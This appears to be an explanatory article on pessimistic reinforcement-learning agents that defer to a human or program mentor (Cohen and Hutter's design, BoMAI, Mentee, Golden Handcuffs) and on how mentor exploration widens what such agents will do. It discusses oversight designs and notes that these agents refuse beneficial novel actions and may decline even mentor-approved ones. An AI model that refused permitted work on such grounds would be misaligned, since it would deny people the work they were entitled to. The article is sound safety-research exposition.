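# Mentor exploration as a source of coverage for a deferential agent

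## What is a pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor, and why do the mentor's habits limit it?

A pessimistic agent is an artificial decision-maker that judges each course of action by its worst plausible result instead of its average one. AI safety researchers have proposed pairing such an agent with a mentor, either a human or an already trusted computer policy, who chooses the action whenever the agent hands over control. This pairing yields strong guarantees against new kinds of disaster, but it also largely limits the agent to what the mentor has already done, because an action that nobody has tried nearly always has some plausible bad result. Mentor exploration is a proposed way to ease this limit, in which the mentor deliberately tries actions outside the normal routine so that the agent can observe the results.

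### Reward, policies, world-models and traps

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. At each step, the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that theorists usually keep between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks the next action, or a probability for each possible action, from the history of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. Value is usually scaled so that a policy that earns 0.7 at every step forever has a value of 0.7.

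The agent does not know its environment, so it uses a set of world-models. Each is a hypothesis that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history and action. Every model starts with a prior weight. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior. A model that gave the observed reward zero probability drops out permanently. Most of the trouble with habitual mentors arises because two models that keep giving the same probability to what happens also keep the same ratio of weights, however many steps the agent observes.

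Some environments contain traps, situations from which no later action leads back to good outcomes. For example, a surgical robot that kills its patient cannot undo the death. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. The agent can then try everything, because it can recover from every mistake. Pessimistic agents are meant for environments where this assumption fails.

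### The agent's definition, and an example

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) defined such an agent for almost any kind of environment. The designers pick a number β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β. It finds each policy's lowest value across the models it kept, then follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. They call an agent with β at 0.95 "95% pessimistic". A separate rule determines when the agent defers, by comparing the value the mentor might achieve with the value the agent can count on.

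The calculation resembles a game against an opponent who sees the agent's plan and then chooses the environment from the hypotheses that the evidence still supports. In a February 2020 forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen imagined building a practical version in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits the past and in which the agent's plan does badly. The formal agent offers a set of theorems, but its inventors acknowledge that it is far too slow to run with any rich set of models.

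Suppose an agent has two actions. It has watched its mentor take one of them, the habitual action, many times, earning 0.7 each time. Nobody has tried the other. Two world-models remain, and both give 0.7 for the habitual action. In model A, which carries 0.9 of the posterior weight, the untried action earns 0.9 at every step. In model B, which carries the remaining 0.1, the untried action leads to a trap, and reward is 0 from then on.

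| Action | Value in model A (weight 0.9) | Value in model B (weight 0.1) | Expected value | Worst case at β = 0.85 | Worst case at β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Untried | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that maximised expected value would switch to the untried action, since its expected value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent does not switch. Model A's weight of 0.9 is less than 0.95, so the agent must also consider model B, which lowers the worst case for the untried action to 0. With β at 0.85, model A is enough by itself, so the agent ignores model B and switches. The agent's choice changes at β = 0.9, the weight of model A, the optimistic model.

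The cautious agent can't learn which model is right by repeating the habitual action. Both models predict that this action earns 0.7, and it always does, so after a thousand repetitions the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1. But if the mentor takes the untried action once and it earns 0.9, model B's weight falls to zero, because model B gave that result no chance. Model A then has all the weight, and the agent adopts the new action at either setting of β.

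The trial could have gone badly, and then both agent and mentor would be in the trap, because they share one environment. So the trial makes sense only if the mentor has better grounds than the agent for thinking the action safe, or can try it somewhere that a bad result does not last. Most real trials are also less conclusive than this one, because when rewards vary by chance, one good result shifts the weights between the models without showing for certain which is right.

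### What the agent can promise

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the true value of the agent's pessimistic policy eventually reaches at least the value of the mentor's policy (Corollary 6). They also prove that the probability that the agent defers goes to 0 (Corollary 7). The agent therefore relies on its mentor at first but eventually acts almost entirely on its own, performing at least as well as the mentor.

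A pessimistic agent can catch up with its mentor because its world-models come to agree, a result that Cohen and Hutter call the "Merging of Top Opinions" lemma. As the history grows, each world-model either comes to predict what the true environment would produce or loses its weight, so the models the agent keeps end up making nearly the same forecasts. The worst case among them is then hardly worse than the truth. As long as the mentor chooses actions with any regularity, the models come to agree about what the mentor's way of acting leads to. The agent could then get the mentor's value by acting as the mentor does, and because it picks the policy with the best worst case, it does at least that well.

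The agreement covers only the paths that the agent and mentor actually follow. In the example, models A and B have merged perfectly in this sense as long as neither the agent nor the mentor takes the untried action. They make identical predictions about everything that happens, and they keep their weights forever. But their predictions about the untried action, the only thing that matters for improving on the habit, differ completely.

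Both performance results describe the long run and give no rate, so they don't show how long the agent takes to catch up. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps rule out the usual kind of bound on lost reward in environments this general. Corollary 6 also compares the agent and mentor only from the agent's current position, regardless of what happened earlier. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider this a weakness. By this measure, an agent that has already fallen into a trap can count as a success, since nobody could do better from inside the trap. The defence against this has to come from the safety result, which covers the agent's whole lifetime.

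That result is Theorem 11, called "Probably Respecting Precedent". An event here is any set of histories that end in an action. One example is "the agent has just opened this valve for the first time", and Cohen's own example in the forum post is "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The theorem covers every event that a computer could recognise within limits of time and memory that the designers fix in advance. For any such event, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent will never cause it for the first time approaches 1. In that case, the event happens only if the mentor causes it first. The designers need only an upper bound on how hard the event is to compute, so they don't have to describe it or even think of it.

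The proof uses an altered model that matches the true environment except that reward is 0 forever once the event has happened. The agent's set of models includes this one because checking for the event adds little computation. Until the event happens, the true and altered models make the same predictions, so the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value. The true model's weight is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever falls to a fraction 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, for the same reason that nobody can expect to profit from betting in a fair game. The altered model's weight therefore has a lower bound too, and if β is close enough to 1, the agent never excludes that model. While the model is included, any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst case of 0. The agent instead takes an action whose worst case is above 0, or defers to the mentor if there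 is no such action.

In the example, model B is such an altered model. It agrees with model A until somebody takes the untried action, and gives only zero rewards afterwards. When the agent at β = 0.95 declines an action that would have earned 0.9, its refusal is an intended result of the theorem.

The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the altered model's prior weight. Cohen and Hutter write that weight as the prior weight of the true environment multiplied by a constant that depends on the event. Suppose, for example, that the true environment starts with a weight of one in a hundred and the altered model has a thousandth of that. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, β must then be within one ten-millionth of 1. A run of mentor-led steps before the agent begins can raise the weight of the true environment considerably, as the paper suggests, but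 the ratio between the two models' weights stays fixed until the event occurs.

So the theorem requires a great deal of pessimism when the event is at all complicated. In the forum post, Cohen acknowledged that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is almost certainly less likely to exceed human performance, although he had not tried to prove the second point. He also wrote that he could not tell how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism high enough for confidence in its safety.

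A further technical condition is that the real environment must always give a reward of at least some small positive amount, so that a reward of zero remains a purely hypothetical disaster. If the operators broke this condition, the performance results would fail, but the safety result would still hold.

### From precedent to the mentor's repertoire

Cohen's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), restated the safety result as the claim that a sufficiently pessimistic learner would probably avoid causing any given novel event that its mentor would never cause. Corollary 12 of Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper, titled "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", applies the same idea to actions. Let the event be "somebody takes an action that the mentor, given this history, had no chance of taking". The mentor cannot cause this event, and by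 Theorem 11 the agent probably will not be the first to cause it. So as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1.

The proof also requires that a computer could work out, within the fixed limits, whether the mentor would ever take a given action. The corollary rules out only actions that the mentor never takes. If the mentor takes an action even one time in a million, the agent may come to take it daily. But the agent first needs evidence good enough to raise the action's worst case above that of the habit.

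The agent does not know which actions the mentor would never take. It has seen only a finite run of the mentor's choices, and an action missing from that run may be one the mentor abhors or one the mentor had no occasion for. A guarantee that holds in either case must keep the agent away from both. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a later, related design, in which designers penalise a learner for straying from a statistical imitation of a trusted policy. With an ordinary imitation, the penalty roughly implements the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", while a pessimistic imitation changes the rule to "Don't do anything I might never do". The second rule is safe, but it can leave the learner unable to act without infinite penalty, because a sufficiently pessimistic imitation may give every course of action a probability of zero.

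The proof of Theorem 11 does not depend on the event being bad. If we replace "the agent has just poisoned the reservoir" with "the agent has just given a patient the drug that cures her", the altered model still exists, matches the past, keeps its weight, and gives the plan a worst case of 0. A rule that blocks disasters nobody has foreseen must also block improvements nobody has foreseen, because the agent cannot tell them apart before the first occurrence. A further corollary in the paper is that, with the same high probability, no unprecedented event of the kind the theorem covers can serve the agent as a means to reward. This will reassure researchers who worry about machines seizing power as a means to an end, but the corollary applies equally to building a better instrument.

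Plaut and colleagues illustrate the predicament with what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it doesn't know which is which. If it avoids an untried action, it might miss the high reward, but if it tries the action, it might be stuck with the low reward. A better algorithm alone cannot solve this. Designers can assume that all errors are recoverable, supply the agent with knowledge in advance, or give it somebody to ask.

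Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found the same limit in an agent that uses a different mechanism. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but its world-models allow for a huge negative reward that the real environment never gives. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose, and a mentor takes over whenever the expected value drops too low. They prove that, for any event with a short enough description, a large enough penalty ensures that the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor does. However, the agent does not distinguish good novel events from bad ones, so it cannot take some benign actions or achieve any outcome that requires more skill than the mentors have. They suggest that more powerful or more "adventurous" mentors may help if formal verification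 can establish that such mentors are safe, but they do not develop the idea.

The agent can still do things that are new in some respect, as every drive to work is. Whether it does depends on how much weight it gives to models that predict a bad outcome. A model in which the car explodes on the first Tuesday after a full moon fits the record, but it needs an arbitrary exception, so a sensible prior gives it little weight, and at β = 0.95 the agent can disregard it. Had model B carried a weight of 0.01 in the example above, the agent would have switched at both settings. The mentor's habits limit the agent most when an untried action differs from the tried ones in a simple, salient way, such as using a new drug or opening a valve that has always been shut, because "things go wrong after this" is then a simple hypothesis and gets more weight. These are also the cases where a large improvement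 is most likely, though that is a guess about the world and not part of the theory.

A commenter on the forum post called the agent a strange conservative, one that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance." This is a fair criticism of the agent's own choices. In an unprecedented emergency, the agent can still defer to the mentor, who can take drastic action, but the response then relies on the mentor's competence, not the agent's.

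### Why the agent does not explore for itself

Reinforcement learners normally run their own trials, but pessimism discourages this. Cohen and Hutter took their inspiration from an optimistic agent, which judges each plan by its best plausible result so that it will explore. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by its worst plausible result instead. In the example, the agent at β = 0.95 will never test the untried action, however long it waits, and the agent at β = 0.85 takes it as if model B did not exist.

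Designers could add an exploration schedule to the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the case against doing so in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, which in the strong version means that in every computable environment the value of the agent's policy converges, with probability 1, to the best value attainable from the agent's current position, regardless of its past errors. They prove that, subject to one assumption about the true environment, for any event, such an agent will either make the event happen or reach a point after which it no longer has recognisable opportunities to make it happen. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, they regard the second condition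 as incapacitation. They observe that mental hospitals know a person can use a pen for self-destruction, and an agent that could not get hold of even a pen would be unable to do many other things.

The assumption, called No Heaven, is that in the true environment no sequence of actions has a value approaching 1, the maximum. The agent may receive perfect rewards infinitely often, but no course of action secures them almost without interruption from some point on. The operators could break the assumption by promising the agent near-maximal reward forever, and an agent that recognised the promise could stop exploring. Its policy would then barely change. The conclusion holds with or without the assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had constructed by that date.

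The theorem holds because an agent that must become optimal in every computable environment can never permanently give up a dangerous action. Suppose the agent has jumped from a great height a finite number of times and intends never to do so again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives perfect reward forever after one more jump. To become optimal in that environment too, the agent has to jump again, and the same argument applies after every jump. If each jump carries at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it cannot survive in the long run. At a 1% chance per jump, fewer than one agent in a hundred would survive 500 jumps.

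The result is almost the same under a weaker standard, which only requires the agent to become optimal on average over time. The agent either causes the event or stops having regular opportunities to cause it.

The result does not apply to agents without a guarantee of becoming optimal. One example is a plain Bayesian agent, which maximises expected value over all its world-models and can decide that further exploration is not worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 for ever. The agent initially assigns half of the weight to the possibility that the second action never gives a reward. At the start, trying that action once and then acting on what it learns is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it takes the second action at step 100 and gets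 nothing, another try is worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe 0.5. The agent then gives up on the action, possibly for ever and possibly just before the rewards begin. That seems reasonable in a dangerous world, but it can make the agent miss better options.

An agent exploring on its own must therefore either risk everything or leave some good options untried. The same three authors conclude that the agent should outsource its exploration to a mentor, and they designed an agent called Mentee that does so. Mentee is guaranteed only to eventually match or exceed the mentor. They add that in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor could not recognise them as dangerous. But the same unfamiliarity also keeps mentors away from good sequences.

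### Habitual demonstration and mentor exploration

Cohen and Hutter assume almost nothing about how the mentor behaves. The mentor's policy has to be one of the countably many that the agent considers possible, but it need not be skilful, consistent or designed to teach. The mentor is usually assumed to follow a habitual policy, which means doing the job with no thought of informing the agent. If a delivery driver takes the same road to the depot every morning, the agent learns that road very well. But its models may still disagree about whether a bridge would save ten minutes or be too weak for the van, and watching the driver take the same road for ten more years will not settle the disagreement.

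In mentor exploration, the driver takes the bridge so that the agent can see the result. If the driver had crossed because of roadworks instead, the agent's posterior would have changed in the same way, since the driver's motive plays no part in Bayes' rule. Many habitual policies contain a good deal of this accidental variety, and an agent learns more from a mentor whose habits vary more. But the job determines which situations accidental variety covers, whereas a mentor who explores can choose those where the agent's leading models make different predictions and that difference is keeping the agent from adopting a better plan.

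When the mentor crosses the bridge, this sets a precedent, an earlier occurrence of the same kind of event, which contradicts the model in which reward stops once anybody crosses. It also widens coverage, the extent to which the recorded situations and actions include those that a plan would involve. In Corollary 12, the actions that "the mentor would never take" are those with zero probability under the policy the mentor actually follows when the agent defers, so a mentor who sometimes crosses bridges for the agent's benefit has fewer such actions than one who never does.

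By Corollary 7, the agent defers less and less over time, because a mentor who keeps to habit has less and less to offer that the agent cannot already get by itself. A mentor who spends the early period on routine, planning to try the interesting things later, may find that the agent has almost stopped deferring by then.

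## How can the mentor's exploration be arranged?

Designers who want a mentor to explore on the agent's behalf must decide when the mentor acts and what the mentor then tries. In the delivery example, the first decision is whether the driver takes the wheel on a particular morning, and the second is whether the van goes over the bridge or along the usual road. Most formal designs specify only the first, with an equation for when the agent hands over control, and leave the mentor's behaviour open. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), for example, the agent decides when to ask a human how to explore, based on its own estimate of how much it would learn.

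### Handing over when there is something to learn

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had already described this agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints, types replies and gives rewards. It acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and tries to earn reward only within the current episode. It plans with its single most probable world-model, so it is not a pessimistic agent. At the start of each episode, BoMAI decides whether it or a mentor will choose the text for the whole episode. The mentor and the operator are different people. To explore in this setting, the mentor would write kinds of answers that the operator had not seen before.

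BoMAI keeps two sets of hypotheses, one about the world and one about the mentor's policy. For every episode that might follow if the mentor took over, it calculates how far that episode would shift its posterior over both sets. The expected information gain is the average of these shifts, weighted by each episode's probability. BoMAI multiplies this gain by a constant, η, and hands the episode to the mentor with probability equal to the product, capped at 1.

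This calculation counts information about the mentor as well as information about the world. In the earlier example, the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to model A and 0.1 to model B. Suppose it also gives 70% to a mentor who only repeats the habit and 30% to a mentor who takes the untried action. If an episode lasts one step, the agent foresees three results: the habit (70%), the new action with a reward of 0.9 (27%), and the new action with a reward of 0 (3%). The expected information gain is about 1.02 bits, so with η at 0.1 the agent hands over about one episode in ten. But 0.88 of those bits are about which kind of mentor it has, and only 0.14 are about the untried action. The agent could therefore hand over many episodes to a mentor with odd but harmless habits and learn little about the world.

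If the agent is certain that the mentor will only repeat the habit, it foresees just one result. Its expected gain from handing over is then zero, so it never hands over, however much it could learn from the untried action.

BoMAI hands over to its mentor less and less often because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Its expected information gain in any episode is at least the probability of a handover multiplied by the expected gain from a handover. Since that probability is itself proportional to the gain, each episode is expected to reduce uncertainty by at least an amount proportional to the square of the handover probability. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the squares of all the handover probabilities have a finite expected sum. The probability can therefore exceed 10%, or any other fixed level, in only finitely many episodes. This does not cap the total number of handovers.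 If the probabilities in successive episodes were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their squares would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of handovers would slowly grow without limit.

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2020, has no episodes, so it also needs a way to choose how long the mentor should act. Some discoveries take several steps in a row, and an agent that considered only the next step would have no reason to begin. At each step, Mentee therefore considers bursts of every length. For a burst of m steps, it calculates the information it would expect from following the mentor for that long, divides by m, multiplies by η and caps the result at 1. It then averages the results, giving a burst of m steps a weight of 1/(m(m + 1)), which is a half for one step and a sixth for two.

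Mentee repeats the calculation for bursts that would have begun a few steps earlier and would still be under way. It chooses at random at every step whether to hand control to the mentor and never commits to a whole burst, so without these backdated bursts it might hand over control for one step and then immediately take it back. Including them keeps the probability of handing over raised for as long as a promising burst would last, which gives the mentor some chance of finishing the burst.

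Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 100 cells. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and traps gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor was programmed to avoid the traps and otherwise move at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The mentor's random walk counts as exploration because it covers safe cells that a mentor heading straight for the nearest dispenser would never visit. However, Mentee maximises expected reward, so the test does not show what a pessimistic agent would have done with the same demonstrations.

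### Handing over when the mentor might earn more

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter decides when to defer by comparing rewards instead of counting information. At each step, it samples one mentor-model and one world-model according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value of letting that mentor act from then on in that world. The agent defers for one step if this value is higher than its own pessimistic value (the worst-case value of its best plan) plus random positive noise. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is 0.

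Thompson sampling is an old exploration method that involves drawing a hypothesis at random and treating it as true. The noise makes the probability of deferral increase with how much better the mentor might do than the agent. Cohen and Hutter suggest, for example, noise spread evenly between 0 and 2.

In the running example, the agent at β = 0.95 has a pessimistic value of 0.7, from the habit. If it is sure that the mentor only repeats the habit, every draw gives the mentor a value of at most 0.7, which never exceeds 0.7 plus positive noise, so the agent never asks. Suppose instead that it assigns a 30% probability to the mentor taking the untried action from now on. It then asks only if it draws that mentor (probability 0.3) and model A (probability 0.9), which together give a value of 0.9, and the noise is below the difference of 0.2 (probability 0.1). The agent asks with probability 0.3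 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.7% at each step, or about once in 37 steps.

The result depends heavily on what kind of explorer the agent expects. In the table, the agent assigns 30% probability to one kind of explorer at a time and 70% to a mentor who only repeats the habit. The discount factor is 0.99, so each step counts for 1% less than the one before.

| What the mentor might do | Mentor's value in model A | Chance that the noise is small enough | Chance of asking at each step |
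|---|---|---|---|
| Take the untried action from now on | 0.9 | 10% | 2.7% |
| Take it on half of all steps, at random | 0.8 | 5% | 1.35% |
| Take it once, then return to the habit | 0.702 | 0.1% | 0.027% |

The agent would learn from a single trial which model is right, and could then earn 0.9 at every step. Yet it would ask for one only about once in 3,700 steps, because its calculation includes the reward the mentor would earn but not what the agent would learn. If the mentor's experiments reduced reward slightly on average, the agent would never request them, except when its pessimistic value is 0. BoMAI and Mentee have the opposite problem, since they will give up reward for information whether or not it could ever improve their reward.

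Designers can change these figures by choosing different noise. The proofs require only that the noise is always positive, is sometimes smaller than any given amount, and sometimes exceeds 1. If it were below 0.2 nine times out of ten, the 2.7% would become 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3%. But no choice of noise helps an agent that expects only the habit, because zero improvement never exceeds positive noise.

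The one-step handover also works poorly for trials that take several steps. Suppose the untried plan produces a result only after the mentor controls three steps in a row, and its first step reveals that the mentor is an explorer. The agent hands over the first step with probability 2.7% and each of the next two with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The mentor would complete the plan about once in 4,600 attempts, because the agent would usually take back control and return to the habit.

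An agent that uses any of these three methods will therefore request exploration only if it already assigns some probability to the mentor doing something new. The 2020 agent must also think that the new behaviour might earn more reward. If a mentor would explore informatively but the agent expects only familiar behaviour, the mentor cannot correct that expectation until the agent next hands over control.

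### Handing over at random

The Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen schedules handovers without estimating what its mentors will do. On each step when it has control, it starts a handover with a probability of one divided by the cube root of the step number, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. It then draws one mentor, using weights that the designers chose in advance, and follows that mentor for a run of steps. The runs lengthen with the logarithm of time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run lasts about 115 steps at step 1,000 and about 230 at step 1,000,000. The runs need to be long enough for the agent to see the benefit of a mentor's plan, which may appear only after many steps. This arrangement takes up a large share of the mentors' time early on.

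A separate trigger for danger hands the next step to a mentor whenever the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or lower. The value can fall that far because the agent's world-models allow for a huge penalty. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of times this trigger fires over the agent's life is finite, though the upper limit rises with the size of the penalty. Most later handovers therefore come from the random schedule.

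BoMAI and Mentee avoid random schedules because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent that explores at random with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something that appears only at rapidly lengthening intervals, and slower decay only moves the problem to rarer events. Ebtekar and Cohen can use a schedule because their guarantee is slightly different. Their agent does about as well as its best mentor from all but a vanishing fraction of steps, so it can miss very rare opportunities and still meet the guarantee. Mentee's shortfall against its mentor disappears altogether in the long run, but with no stated rate.

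Other designs use simpler cues. Cohen and colleagues review earlier agents that ask for help when their best and worst actions look almost equally good, when a low reward seems likely, or when the current state is unlike any they know. Plaut and colleagues' agent also asks when it meets a situation unlike its past experience. This helps on an unfamiliar road, but the bridge in the delivery example is on a route the agent has seen every day. Only the action is new, so a test for unfamiliar situations would not by itself prompt the agent to ask.

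### When the mentor starts exploring late

A mentor may work normally for a long time before deciding to explore, perhaps after noticing that the agent has stopped improving. Under the 2020 rule, the agent is slow to discover this change because it updates its mentor-models only on steps when it defers. Its models are therefore based entirely on the routine it saw when it was still deferring.

One mentor in the table tries the untried action on half of all steps. The agent starts with 30% weight on this mentor and defers with probability 1.35%. Each time it defers and sees the mentor take the habitual action, the odds on an explorer halve. After ten such steps the weight is about 0.04%, and the agent defers about once in 53,000 steps. If the mentor then begins to explore, the agent's posterior over mentor-models stays the same until it next defers, because the mentor acts only on those steps.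 If the agent had considered only explorers who always take the untried action, seeing the habitual action once would have ruled them out, and it would never defer again.

This is compatible with the guarantee that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, which assumes that the mentor's true policy is among the agent's mentor-models. A policy can depend on the whole history, so "keep to the habit for 10,000 steps, then explore" is a single policy. If the agent includes it from the start, this policy fits the routine perfectly and never loses weight relative to the plain habit. The agent will sometimes draw it and ask, so a mentor who explores late eventually gets a turn. But if the policy has a weight of one in a million, the wait in our example would average about 11 million steps, and the theorem sets no limit on it.

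Cohen and Hutter don't discuss late exploration, but their definitions suggest some remedies. The mentor can explore during an opening run of mentor-led steps. Operators can also announce a later change in the mentor's behavior. Suppose a mentor-model predicts that the mentor will keep to the habit until a notice appears, then take the untried action. No amount of routine rules this model out, because it predicts the habitual actions until the notice. If it has a weight of 5% when the notice arrives, the agent starts asking the mentor roughly once every 220 steps. This works only if the designers gave such models a reasonable weight in advance.

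The mentor could also take control without waiting for a request. The agent updates its posterior over world-models on every step, whoever chose the action, so it would learn as much about the bridge if the mentor crossed it uninvited. The formal design doesn't cover this, though, so someone would have to check whether the proofs still hold. These arrangements are less necessary with Golden Handcuffs, because at step 1,000,000 the agent still starts a random handover about once in every 100 steps that it controls, even if its mentors have never shown it anything new.

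BoMAI and Mentee can have the same problem, because they also learn about the mentor only from the steps they hand over, and the expected information gain from a mentor who looks predictable is small. However, a single surprising action by the mentor during a rare handover would raise the expected gain again.

### Deciding what the mentor tries

The simplest way to direct a mentor is to tell them to vary their actions. None of these four designs includes such an instruction, but all of them allow it, since a mentor acting under instructions is just another policy. Some theorists instead assume that the mentor's actions vary. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy assumed in 2019 that the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, in environments with a finite number of fully visible states. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it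 there, and its total regret is finite. This is a strong assumption to make about a human, since a driver who would never cross the bridge violates it if the bridge is the best route.

A mentor can explore by choosing actions at random. Cohen and Hutter give a formal example in which a mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. They prove that, however pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half of the time. The random mentor in Mentee's grid is an experimental example, and engineers can get a similar effect by adding noise to a demonstrator's actions. But random choices become less likely to complete a plan as the plan gets longer. If a plan takes five particular steps and each step offers ten actions, a mentor who chooses at random will complete it once in 100,000 attempts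 on average.

An agent could instead ask the mentor to take a specific action. In the four designs, the agent only hands over control, and the mentor decides what to do. The mathematics for a more specific request already exists in Inq, an earlier agent by the three researchers who designed Mentee. Inq finds the course of action from which it expects to learn the most, then carries it out. Mentee uses nearly the same calculation but applies it to its prediction of the mentor's behaviour. A designer could let the agent search as Inq does and send the result to the mentor as a request, although the Mentee paper does not propose this.

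In the running example, if the mentor were sure to comply, requesting the untried action would give the agent an expected 0.47 bits of information about the world, compared with 0.14 bits from an open handover. The agent would also no longer need to expect the mentor to explore, only to comply. But the most informative requests often concern actions that the agent's models cannot rule out as disastrous, so a mentor who complied automatically would remove the protection that the agent's pessimism was meant to provide.

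Designers might therefore have the agent propose a plan for the mentor to check and, if satisfied, carry out. In the closest work these papers describe, Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a human should block catastrophic actions until a second AI system, trained on the human's interventions, could take over. Cohen and colleagues call this a better solution than Mentee wherever the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise. They doubt that mentors can do so in complex environments, where a mentor may avoid dangerous actions only because those actions are unfamiliar, a protection that a proposal from the agent would remove.

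A veto also leaves the agent to carry out the action, and a pessimistic agent may refuse even with permission, because approved actions still end badly in some of its world-models and the mentor's approval does not rule those models out. If the mentor carries out the plan instead, the result becomes part of the history, and the agent can learn from it without having to try the plan first.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a way to make such checking more reliable, although for BoMAI's written answers rather than actions for a mentor. If operators discover that one of BoMAI's solutions was faulty, they use what they learned to judge the next one. They then spend an episode asking BoMAI for the best argument that the new solution will fail, and return to that solution better able to evaluate it. The sketch is informal, and they did not test it.

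Designers can also get variety by using several mentors with different habits. Of these methods, only this one is part of a formal design with a proved rate of learning. Ebtekar and Cohen allow a set of mentors, and their agent learns to do about as well as whichever mentor is best in the current situation. The mentors' coverage combines, because the agent's policy can go wherever any of them has gone first. If one driver uses the bridge and another the tunnel, the agent sees both routes without either driver doing anything unusual.

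However, the agent can't choose which mentor to call, because the weights are fixed. It can't pick the driver who knows the bridge when the bridge matters. A mentor who seldom gets a turn also contributes slowly. Part of the bound on the agent's losses grows with the inverse square of a mentor's share of the random handovers, so that part is 100 times larger for a mentor with a 1% share than for one with a 10% share. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments with the agent.

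Cohen and colleagues mention more adventurous mentors but don't develop the idea. Such mentors would first need formal verification, which seems more feasible for a program than for a person, and the designs allow programs as mentors. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an existing agent that people trust on a particular task, even if it performs imperfectly. Engineers could write a mentor program to explore on purpose and give it a small share of the handovers alongside more conventional mentors. It remains an open question whether anyone could show that a program is both adventurous enough to be useful and safe enough to trust.

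## How much must the mentor try before the agent will act?

A single trial was enough to decide between models A and B, but when rewards vary by chance, a pessimistic agent needs more trials of the alternative before it gives up a familiar habit. The number of trials needed depends mainly on how much better the alternative is. The mentor's workload also depends on how rarely the mentor tries the alternative.

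### A count for two actions

Suppose the agent knows that the habit earns 0.7 on average, and the mentor's trials of an alternative have averaged 0.8. One common form of pessimism subtracts a penalty from each average that shrinks as trials accumulate. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard penalty is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of trials and δ limits the chance that the true average lies below the reduced one. With δ at 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.1 after about 150 trials. Until then, the alternative's reduced average stays below 0.7, so the agent keeps to the habit.

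A mentor who tries the alternative in 1% of decisions takes about 15,000 decisions to supply 150 trials. At 10%, the mentor takes 1,500.

| Average reward of the alternative | Trials needed | Mentor decisions at 1% | Mentor decisions at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 | 1,700 | 170 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 3,800 | 380 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.75 | 600 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.71 | about 15,000 | 1,500,000 | 150,000 |

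Small improvements take many trials to prove, because halving the advantage over the habit quadruples the number of trials needed. Extra confidence adds comparatively few. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of trials needed for an average of 0.8 from 150 to 346.

Even an alternative that earned the maximum reward every time would need 17 trials before the agent adopted it. If a mentor spread 150 trials evenly over ten alternatives, each would get 15, and the agent would adopt none of them, whatever the results. With this type of agent, a mentor with limited time does better to repeat a few promising alternatives than to sample many.

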